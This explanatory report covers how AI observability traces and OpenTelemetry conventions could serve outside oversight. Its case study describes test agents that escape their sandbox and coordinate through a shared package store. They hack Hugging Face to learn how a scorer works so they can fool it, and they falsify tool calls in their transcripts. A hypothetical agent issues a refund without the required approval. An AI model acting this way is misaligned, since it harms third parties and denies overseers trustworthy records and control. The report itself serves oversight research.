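# Using AI observability tools for external oversight

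## What observability tools record and why outsiders want the records

Observability tools record what software does while it runs, so that its engineers can later work out why it was slow, costly or wrong. Many companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use these tools. The records matter most when the product is an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. An agent calls other programs to search a customer database, send an email or make a payment, and it may take many steps on one request while nobody watches.

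A regulator may need these records to check whether an agent had permission before it acted, and someone harmed by a mistake may want them to find out how it happened. Most of the records stay inside the firm that runs the system. Whether outsiders could use them as evidence depends heavily on what the tools capture.

### Logs, metrics, traces and transcripts

Most of the vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, the open standard for producing and transmitting this kind of data. Its *Observability primer* describes observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. "Outside" here means outside the program, and the person asking normally works for the company that runs it.

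A *log* is a time-stamped message, such as a record that the program began answering a request for its home page at 13:26. Nearly all software writes logs, but it is often impossible to tell from a single line whose request it belonged to. A *metric* is a number computed over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the past hour. The usual metrics for language models include counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A metric can show that failures doubled on Tuesday, but not what went wrong in any one of them.

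A *trace* is the linked record of everything a system did to handle one task or request. It consists of *spans*, each covering one timed step. Every span has an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier of its own and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the span above it. In the worked example in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, three spans share a trace identifier, and two of them list the third as their parent. A program can use these identifiers to reconstruct the tree of spans, even when the steps ran on different machines. Each span also has *attributes* (or fields), named values that describe the step. For a step that puts an item in a shopping cart, these might be the IDs of the user, the item and the cart. OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names for common attributes, called semantic conventions, including a set for generative AI.

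In an AI application, the steps are mostly model calls and tool calls. The monitoring company Datadog sorts them into seven kinds of span in its *Agent Observability Terms and Concepts*. A question to a customer-service chatbot might produce an agent span at the root and, beneath it, a retrieval span for looking up a policy document, a tool span for querying an order and a couple of model spans. A model span can hold the prompt, the reply, the model's settings, the token counts and any error message.

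A *transcript* is the full text of one agent run. It includes the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the reasoning text the model writes while working out what to do. Traces preserve structure and timing but may omit the text, whereas a transcript may omit the timing. If the traces include the text, software can convert them into a transcript. LangChain's *Observability concepts*, its guide to LangSmith, describes a view close to a transcript, called a trajectory, which flattens a session's traces into one ordered list of messages.

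### How the data get from the application to the tool

Arize's *How Tracing Works*, part of the documentation for Phoenix, divides the process into three parts. First, developers instrument the application by adding code that makes it produce spans. They can mark each function they want to track by hand, or load a plug-in that automatically captures calls to well-known model providers. An exporter then sends the spans out of the application to a collector, which displays them for engineers to search. The other tools work in much the same way but use different names. A span is called a "run" in LangSmith and an "observation" in Langfuse, an open-source competitor.

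Langfuse's *Core Concepts* says that because the tool uses OpenTelemetry, a company can send the same traces to several destinations, one of which could in principle belong to an auditor. The page also describes how traces can be lost by accident. Langfuse holds them in memory and sends them in batches to avoid slowing the application down, so a short program that exits before the next batch loses any unsent traces unless its developer told it to send everything first. LangSmith's hosted service deletes traces 180 days after they arrive, except for limited metadata, unless someone has copied them into a permanent dataset. That leaves plenty of time to fix a bug, but anyone investigating a complaint that surfaces in the seventh month would find the uncopied traces gone.

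How much text the tools keep also depends on configuration. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents run scientific computing jobs. Its operators always receive metrics (tokens, durations, cost per user). They receive traces, which contain the prompts and the details of tool calls, only for users who have opted in. If the software cannot read a user's setting, it treats the user as having opted out. Operators of such a system therefore have complete spending figures but only a partial record of what the agents did.

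### Earlier proposals for records that outsiders could use

The idea of recording an autonomous machine for the benefit of an investigator is older than the current tools. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the proposal and listed what nobody had yet settled: which data to record, how often, over what window of time, and how to protect privacy. Later work filled in some of this. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) had the box store time-stamped data and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI, overwriting the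 oldest entries as it went. (By its account a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds.)

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard. Winfield announced it in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), where he gave accident investigation as the first reason for a standard and debugging as the second. He also acknowledged that the draft was incomplete and specified only the data and their format. After five years, the proposal had produced test devices and this partial standard. Winfield was still hoping that manufacturers would build the boxes, but they have to be persuaded, because they may see little benefit to themselves in a recorder made for investigators.

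*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) moved the question from robots to software. It defined visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and it assessed three ways of getting that information. With agent identifiers, a bank or website would know that it was dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would flag bad behaviour immediately. Activity logs would store an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Much of this looked feasible because the deployer, the organisation that runs the system and serves it to users, can already see those inputs and outputs. When a user downloads a model and runs it privately, there is no deployer to see them. The paper did not recommend adopting the measures immediately, largely because they could also be used for surveillance.

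Their separation of monitoring from logging matters in practice because a company can watch its AI closely and still have no records to show an investigator a month later. Chan and colleagues noted that some cloud providers already offered business customers live checks for abuse without lasting logs (Google's version kept them for 72 hours). Observability tools have the opposite limitation. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) calls them inherently retrospective because they collect data for later inspection and do not themselves change what an agent does. A company can connect an alarm to the same stream of data, but the alarm is a separate control.

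In evaluation before release, by contrast, testers choose the tasks and see how the model performs on them. (Datadog uses "evaluations" differently, to mean quality scores for an application's outputs, including those in recorded traces.) Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argued that pre-release tests cannot fully predict what happens in use, partly because connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in unpredictable ways. They wanted governments to collect and link three kinds of information: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what harms or near misses result. Their four recommendations were to prioritise incident reporting, to set up voluntary or compulsory channels for gathering data, to start requesting specific figures while hiring people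 able to analyse them, and to support technical aids to visibility such as agent logs. They noted that the EU AI Act already required some reporting after release.

Most of the figures on their sample list are totals, such as the volume of model use by industry or the extent to which applications give models access to tools like a web browser. Nobody could reconstruct an accident from these totals, but a government could learn from them that most employers in a sector were screening job applicants with the same model.

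### Who would read the records, and for what

From here on, "outside reader" means anyone who examines the records and is controlled by neither the deployer nor the provider (the company that developed the model). These readers want quite different things.

A regulator checking compliance needs records with the fields that the rule depends on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. For example, if a rule requires an agent to get a user's approval before using a certain tool, but no relevant step in the record has a field for approvals, then compliance is undecidable, however many events the company has logged.

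An investigator reconstructing an event needs a record of everything that happened, including failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The agent might first have tried to send a different email, run into a policy check, reworded the message and obtained a human's approval on the second attempt. A record of only the database query and the final email would omit these steps, so the investigator could not tell an ordinary action from a successful attempt to get round the rules.

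Researchers who study patterns, such as how often agents exceed their instructions, want many records and seldom care whose they are. An auditor tests a company's claims about itself, and so must consider whether the company selected or edited the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a third party affected by an agent's action may need only a record of that action, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. A full trace would help that person little and might expose other people.

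Chan and colleagues offer a way to sort these needs by separating two choices about access, granularity and quantity. Granularity can be summary statistics, individual records with identities removed, or records that identify people. Quantity can range from every record, to those matching an approved search, to particular records that the reader has shown a compelling reason to see. An investigator typically needs a few identifiable records, while a researcher needs many anonymous ones. *Record-level access* is permission to read individual traces or transcripts, and *aggregate access* covers only totals, rates and summaries.

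### The case for reuse, in six premises

Observability records are attractive because they already exist. Winfield and Jirotka had to ask manufacturers to install a recorder, whereas companies that use observability tools have already installed one for their own convenience. The corporate compliance design in *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) builds on this, using data that firms already collect for operations to discover AI systems their compliance staff didn't know about. Agents are also better suited to recording than people are. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, developers can design an agent to produce a detailed record of its activities automatically, which no human employee does.

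Getting from there to external oversight takes six premises.

1. The records share a format, so that someone who can read one company's traces can read another's.
2. They hold the facts that matter for safety. Timings and token counts do not reveal who approved a payment.
3. They are complete. Companies can save money by sampling, which means keeping only a share of their traces, and the trace an investigator needs may be among those discarded.
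4. An outsider can verify that nobody has altered them.
5. Companies can share them without exposing the people whose words and data they contain.
6. Outsiders have the right to read them, and also the means: skilled staff, software and money.

Nian and colleagues reach a similar list by asking instead what an auditor needs for a defensible verdict. Their five conditions are a usable record of each action, coverage of the whole run, enough information to check a rule, a traceable chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. These correspond roughly to premises 2, 3 and 4. They treat privacy as a constraint on how to design an audit. The list omits a common format and a right of access, presumably because the auditor they have in mind can already open and read the files. For an outsider, getting these two things is often the first obstacle.

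How much each premise matters depends on who is using the records. A researcher can do good work with a random sample of traces, which might be worthless to an investigator who needs the records from one particular afternoon. Verification matters less to a company's own engineers than to anyone else, and people enthusiastic about reusing the records tend to overlook it. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a governance platform based on OpenTelemetry, says observability provides "immutable ground truth". That overstates what ordinary tools provide, since only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records against undetected changes.

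The main doubt about using these records for oversight is that engineers designed them for themselves. OpenTelemetry's standard for enough instrumentation is that an application's developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more. That standard makes sense for developers, who can add a missing field and run the program again, but an investigator has only what the company recorded the first time.

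In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish telemetry, the raw traces, logs and metrics, from observability, the ability to answer questions with them. Their proposed test is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the information the agent looked up, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the studies of AI trading agents they reviewed recorded everything needed to do this. Diagnosing failures is hard even with records. On one benchmark they cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failed multi-agent runs, but found the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

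Shi and DiFranzo worry about a subtler failure, in which a company treats its detailed traces as sufficient for accountability. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 6 were clear about where a person or a rule could stop the agent, 2 about how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 about how anyone could challenge it. They chose the sample for its technical detail and looked only at public material, so the counts cannot show what controls companies have built but not disclosed.

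## What outside investigators learned from agent transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. The company cooperated with the researchers and gave them the full reasoning text, which is more than most outside readers can expect, so the problems they still ran into are useful for judging the six premises.

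### The incident

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to exploit it to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. To contain them, it relied on an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, because 198 were never solved by any model in any of OpenAI's attempts.

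Some of the agents discovered they could use a shared store of software packages to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data.

OpenAI was recording its agents throughout but didn't notice that they had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about odd activity inside its systems. Its staff had nearly caught the problem on 27 June, when they traced suspicious network traffic to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI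 had software that checked models' reasoning text for trouble, but it had mostly used it on internal coding agents, not on research runs like these.

### Three people, six days

The outside investigators' account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study risks from advanced AI. METR had been asking for this kind of access. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the hack, The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

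The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two they had expected, over three visits between late July and mid-August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Once reassembled, the entries came to over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the unreleased research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

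Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. For each of twelve behaviours, such as trying to warn a human, they had the model go through every transcript, pick out relevant passages and rate them from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The work used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of the model). OpenAI supplied the credits free and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

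The output was well over a thousand pages long, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand. They caught one analysis agent leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to side with whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the write-up did not plainly describe this as deceptive.

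Sol was itself the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. They never caught it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Perrigo (2026) drew attention to the same paradox in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had that much time.

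### What the transcripts revealed

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts come from simple searches and a sweep of every transcript, and they are probably the most reliable numbers in the report. The findings about motive are more interesting, and they could not have come from ordinary logs.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had little need to steal the test answers, though that seemed the obvious motive, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI had never switched on such a check,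 so the agents could have just submitted their flags.

The investigators had an analysis agent sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other runs for about 30 percent. This split is rough, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, someone with only the tool calls would have seen agents downloading private test data and reasonably concluded that they wanted the answers.

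The agents also often wrote that they knew they were out of bounds. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one. Findings of this kind are weaker than the counts of agents because they depend on the search catching every instance.

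These findings assume that the reasoning text is a reasonably accurate account of why the agents acted as they did. The investigators looked for agents falsifying their reasoning to mislead the scorer and found none, although many were prone to falsifying the record of their actions.

### Missing times and missing transcripts

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the actions in between had no timestamps, which traces normally include. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the computing power and time available. Without timestamps, nobody could tell which agent had an idea first or who was answering whom.

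The investigators estimated the missing times from places where a transcript showed the time, for example because the agent had asked its computer for the date. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the predictions fell within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions as a check, so its systems evidently still held this information.

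The selection of transcripts was a bigger problem. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for terms connected with the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web addresses. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the first set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board.

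The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. They learned from the larger set that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one that had handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. They also discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators had been prepared to publish after the second visit, with a warning about the gaps, but readers would then have learned neither fact.

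The investigators repeated the tracing test on the full set. They traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that sent them, six more to the agent but not the action, and one to neither. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The rest was missing mostly because transcripts stopped early or an agent's environment had reset and wiped part of its history.

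The estimate covers only the message board. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the search would not have found an agent that never used the board. The investigators believed these other channels carried a small share of the traffic.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total. The transcript showed a different command from the one the agent's computer ran, or a result that the command had not produced. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents were practising for the scorer they imagined, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents meant to deceive human readers.

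That is only partly reassuring, because the sweep that found the 96 cases missed others that the investigators already knew about, and a skilful forgery would be harder to spot than a clumsy one. The investigators thought it unlikely that they had missed much, because they would then have expected to see some half-successful attempts too. They also found no agent that had deleted or rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, though many had tried.

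The message board raises a similar doubt. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI acknowledged that agents had tried to tamper with their logs, but said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found, which was altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI shared, but neither side explains whether they do. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

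### OpenAI's terms, and whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR had earlier proposed asking three more questions about any such incident: whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those three were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

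The investigators were free to outline the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private draft quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits. They stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text noted.

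Critics replied that a report edited on these terms was not independent in any ordinary sense, because OpenAI could remove what it disliked and decline to invite the same people next time. Some wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have.

METR partly answered this in a footnote to the report. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that these concerns had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions. The admission is candid, but readers cannot tell which judgment calls were affected. Still, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company twice invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps. Readers therefore have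 more reason to trust what the report says than to assume that it leaves out nothing important.

### What OpenAI disclosed itself

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. At 37 pages, it was shorter than the investigators' 91-page report, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but it covered a longer period and much that the outsiders could not examine. OpenAI traced the message boards back to training runs in May and admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also said that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

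Forlini also listed as missing the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the messages the agents had left for one another. Hugging Face's own report on the attack had included code and evidence from its systems. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI had left the most important questions mostly unanswered and had reflected little on its decisions or safety culture.

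The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so comparing the two accounts is a modest check on both. The investigators put three key steps in the attack at about 09:40 on 10 July and about 04:40 and 16:00 on 11 July, close to the 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07 in OpenAI's timeline. However, they relied on company timelines for some technical details. The accounts differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found, with the investigators reporting two and OpenAI 14. OpenAI also described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which the investigators considered a secondary explanation.

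Some of OpenAI's claims had no outside check. The company said that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigators could not test this because safeguards were out of scope. METR says one of its employees and one from Redwood have since spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and have found a number of new weaknesses.

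### Which premises the case tests

| Difficulty | Premise it tests | How the investigators coped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions had no timestamps | 2, useful fields | Estimated times from clocks the agents had seen |
| The first selection held about 30 percent of the relevant activity | 3, completeness | Traced sampled messages, then got a larger set from OpenAI |
| Agents had falsified tool calls | 4, integrity | Searched for signs of tampering, without certainty |
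| OpenAI set the scope and could redact | 6, the right to read | Published the terms and a statement on redactions |
| The transcripts were too long for people to read | 6, the means to read | Used AI agents, on credits from OpenAI |

The case provides little evidence about a common format (premise 1), because all the transcripts came from one company. But the investigators spent part of their first visit having AI agents build tools to make the transcripts easier to navigate. Anyone comparing two companies' records might have to build such tools for each company.

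It provides even less evidence about privacy (premise 5). OpenAI made most of its redactions to protect trade secrets, and the agents were working on test problems without customers. Nearly every transcript from a customer-service agent would involve a customer.

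## Do AI traces share a common format?

Most AI observability tools now structure their records as traces made up of spans, but many still use different names for the facts inside them. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. A regulator comparing customer-service agents at fifty firms could open every firm's files but might have to translate each set separately before comparing them.

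OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI are the main attempt to create a common format. The project formed a group to write them in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from Greptime, whose database stores this kind of data. The group first aimed only to get different tools to record the model's name, token counts and latency in the same way. It has since moved on to agents and the tools they use.

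### The types of span and how they connect

Four types of span matter most for oversight, and all of them appeared in the earlier chatbot example. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers *model calls*, *retrievals* and *tool executions*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers *agent invocations*. An agent invocation is one task handed to an agent, from start to finish. Any step that begins while the agent's span is open normally becomes a child of that span, and a tool execution's span can have its own children if the tool starts further steps.

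This gets harder when a tool runs on another company's computers, because the two companies keep separate records. The usual solution is a web standard called W3C Trace Context. The caller attaches two identifiers to its request, one for the whole trace and one for its current span. The receiving service copies the trace identifier into its own span and lists the caller's span as the parent. Anyone who obtains both companies' records can then join them into one tree.

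If either side leaves this out, the two sides produce unconnected traces. Greptime describes this as a common fault in systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The agent produced one trace and the tool's server produced another. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP to address this, but they work only when both sides adopt them.

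### What the conventions require and what they leave optional

Each attribute has a requirement level, which tells the people who write recording software when to include it.

| Level | What software that follows the conventions does | Examples for a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always records the attribute | Operation name, provider name |
| Conditionally required | Records it when a stated condition holds | Requested model, if available; type of error, if the call failed |
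| Recommended | Normally records it, but may leave it out | Model that replied, token counts, server address |
| Opt-in | Records it only if someone turns it on | Prompts, replies, system instructions |

(System instructions are the standing orders that a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it.)

Only two attributes of a model call are required. A tool execution has one required attribute, the operation name, which shows only that the agent used some tool. The tool's name is recommended but not required, and its input and output are opt-in, as are the search query and the list of documents found in a retrieval. An agent invocation must include the operation and the provider, plus the agent's name, identifier and version if the software has them.

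These levels apply only to recorded spans. Developers often run tools directly from their own code, where automatic recording may miss them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand but does not require it. A company could leave out every payment its agent makes and still have a trace in which each span follows the conventions.

Even a required attribute, such as the provider's name, can be wrong. The recording software infers the name as best it can, so the recorded value, in OpenTelemetry's words, "may differ from the actual model provider". Many hosting companies offer other firms' models through an interface copied from OpenAI's, and software that detects this interface may record "openai" regardless of who made or runs the model. This will hardly mislead an engineer who chose the host, but it could badly distort a regulator's count of how many firms depend on each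 provider. The model names and the server address may reveal the real system, but none of them is always required.

OpenTelemetry made the text opt-in because it is bulky and often sensitive, and because companies may want to let more people see the timings than the customers' messages. It offers developers three arrangements:

1. Record no instructions, prompts or replies. This is the default.
2. Record them on the spans, which OpenTelemetry thinks suits testing environments and other cases where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules.
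3. Store the text elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live products that handle a lot of data or sensitive data.

The third is probably the best for customers' privacy, but it is awkward for an outsider, who needs permission to access a second store. It also weakens the common format. In the text that preceded version 1.41, OpenTelemetry had not settled how to write the reference, and the text included a note to document a common approach.

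### An unapproved refund in eight spans

Suppose an online furniture shop has an AI agent that handles complaints. The shop's policy requires staff to approve any refund over £100. A customer writes that a £240 chair arrived broken and that a manager has already agreed to a refund. No manager has agreed to one, but the agent issues the refund.

The agent runs on a customised model called shop-chat-2, which the shop rents from a hosting company through an OpenAI-style interface. A separate payment service moves the money. The table shows the trace, with times in seconds from the start of the task.

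| Span | Time | Parent | Content capture off | Added with content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent invocation | 0.0–9.1 | None | Provider "openai"; agent "refund-helper", version 1.3 | The customer's message and the agent's final reply |
| 2. Model call | 0.0–2.1 | 1 | Provider "openai"; model "shop-chat-2"; 910 tokens in, 48 out; stopped to use tools | System instructions; the customer's claim that a manager agreed; requests to look up the order and the policy |
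| 3. Tool execution | 2.1–2.4 | 1 | Tool "get_order" | Order number; price of £240 |
| 4. Retrieval | 2.4–2.7 | 1 | Data source "shop-policies" | Search for "refund damaged furniture"; identifier of the policy found |
| 5. Model call | 2.7–5.6 | 1 | Provider "openai"; model "shop-chat-2"; 1,640 tokens in, 61 out; stopped to use a tool | The policy, including the £100 limit; a request to pay £240 |
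| 6. Tool execution | 5.6–7.2 | 1 | Tool "issue_refund" | Order number; amount of £240; result "paid" |
| 7. Payment service handles the request | 5.7–7.1 | 6 | Tool "issue_refund"; session identifier | Amount and result, if the payment service captures content too |
| 8. Model call | 7.2–9.1 | 1 | Provider "openai"; model "shop-chat-2"; 1,750 tokens in, 70 out; stopped normally | A reply telling the customer that the money is on its way |

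With content capture off, an outside reader can see that the agent looked up an order, searched the policies and called a tool named "issue_refund", apparently without an error. The reader cannot see the amount, the customer's claim or the £100 limit, and so has no reason to pick this trace out from thousands of proper refunds. Developers name their own tools, so if the shop had called this one "process_request", the trace would not show that any money had moved.

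The timings help a little. The refund began as soon as the model's request was complete, so nobody could have approved it in between, though a manager could have approved it the day before.

With content capture on, the trace shows almost everything that happened. The text sent to the model included the policy, the customer claimed to have approval, and the model still generated a request for a £240 refund. The trace contains no sign of a manager's approval. Nobody may have approved the refund, or a manager may have approved it by phone. The trace can't distinguish between these because the conventions for these spans have no attribute for approvals.

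The provider's name is wrong under both settings, so an investigator who relied on it would write to OpenAI about a model that a different company hosts. The investigator could find the right company if the shop's software recorded the server address.

### Versions 1.37 to 1.41, and the lack of a stable release

The refund trace would have looked different before version 1.37 of the conventions, released in mid-2025. Earlier versions recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search. Version 1.37 gathered the text into three attributes, for system instructions, input messages and output messages. It also replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

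According to Greptime's list of later changes, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and a standard way to record quality scores. Version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, so the payment service's span had no standard form before then. The retrieval span was added only in 1.40. Version 1.41 required a tool span's title to include the tool's name, which would make the name harder to leave out. It also added a span for fixed workflows and a count of the tokens a model uses in reasoning.

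Old names stay in use after the conventions change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing recording software should keep using version 1.36 or earlier by default, and switch to the newest version only when a user asks for it. This keeps companies' dashboards from suddenly breaking, but it can mislead a regulator. If a regulator searched for `gen_ai.provider.name`, a company still on the old default would show zero results and no error, as if it had made no model calls.

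In May 2026, OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions so that they could change on their own schedule (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The old web address now holds only OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice directing readers to the new repository. Version 1.42.0 of the main conventions marked the old definitions as deprecated only because they had moved.

According to Wang, the new repository had no official release of any kind on 21 August 2026, and its status was still "Development". In May, Greptime had found no public timetable for a stable release, though it thought that the core ideas had settled and that companies could reasonably build on them. That may be good advice for engineers, who can update their code when an attribute name changes. A regulator cannot update a rule as easily, so a rule that includes attribute names would at least have to specify a version.

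### How closely the tools follow the conventions

*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, May 2026) ranks the software that companies use to produce these traces by how well it follows the conventions. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, describes the ranking as personal. Datadog sells an observability product, so the ranking is not neutral, but the faults it describes are specific enough for others to check.

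Tools vary a good deal in how closely they follow the conventions. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a program had to convert token counts back into numbers before adding them up. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes on the parent span, where the conventions call for separate child spans. In the refund trace, this would merge the payment into a larger step, and a reader searching for tool executions would miss it. Software from Microsoft, Amazon and Pydantic was among the closest to the conventions.

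OpenInference, the naming scheme behind Arize's Phoenix, came near the bottom. It dates from 2023 or early 2024, when several groups invented their own names because OpenTelemetry had none. Its attributes begin with `llm.` rather than OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.`. Groves found that when OpenInference's adapters received data that already used OpenTelemetry's conventions, they replaced the standard names with OpenInference's. Langfuse did much the same with its own names.

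The ranking measures conformity and is a poor guide to how much each tool records. A trace from Phoenix could hold everything an investigator needs under unfamiliar names. OpenInference still produces OpenTelemetry spans with the usual identifiers and parents, and Traccia, the governance platform, also builds on OpenTelemetry. An outsider could therefore draw the tree for a trace from either one fairly easily, but might need a translation table to read the labels.

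Translation is easiest when thousands of companies use the same few tools, because one table then works for all of them. But Groves says many live products use recording code that their companies wrote themselves. Some of this code follows the conventions perfectly, while some uses names made up from internal jargon or attaches messages to unrelated spans. AI coding assistants may be adding to the problem, because most of the existing code they imitate predates version 1.37.

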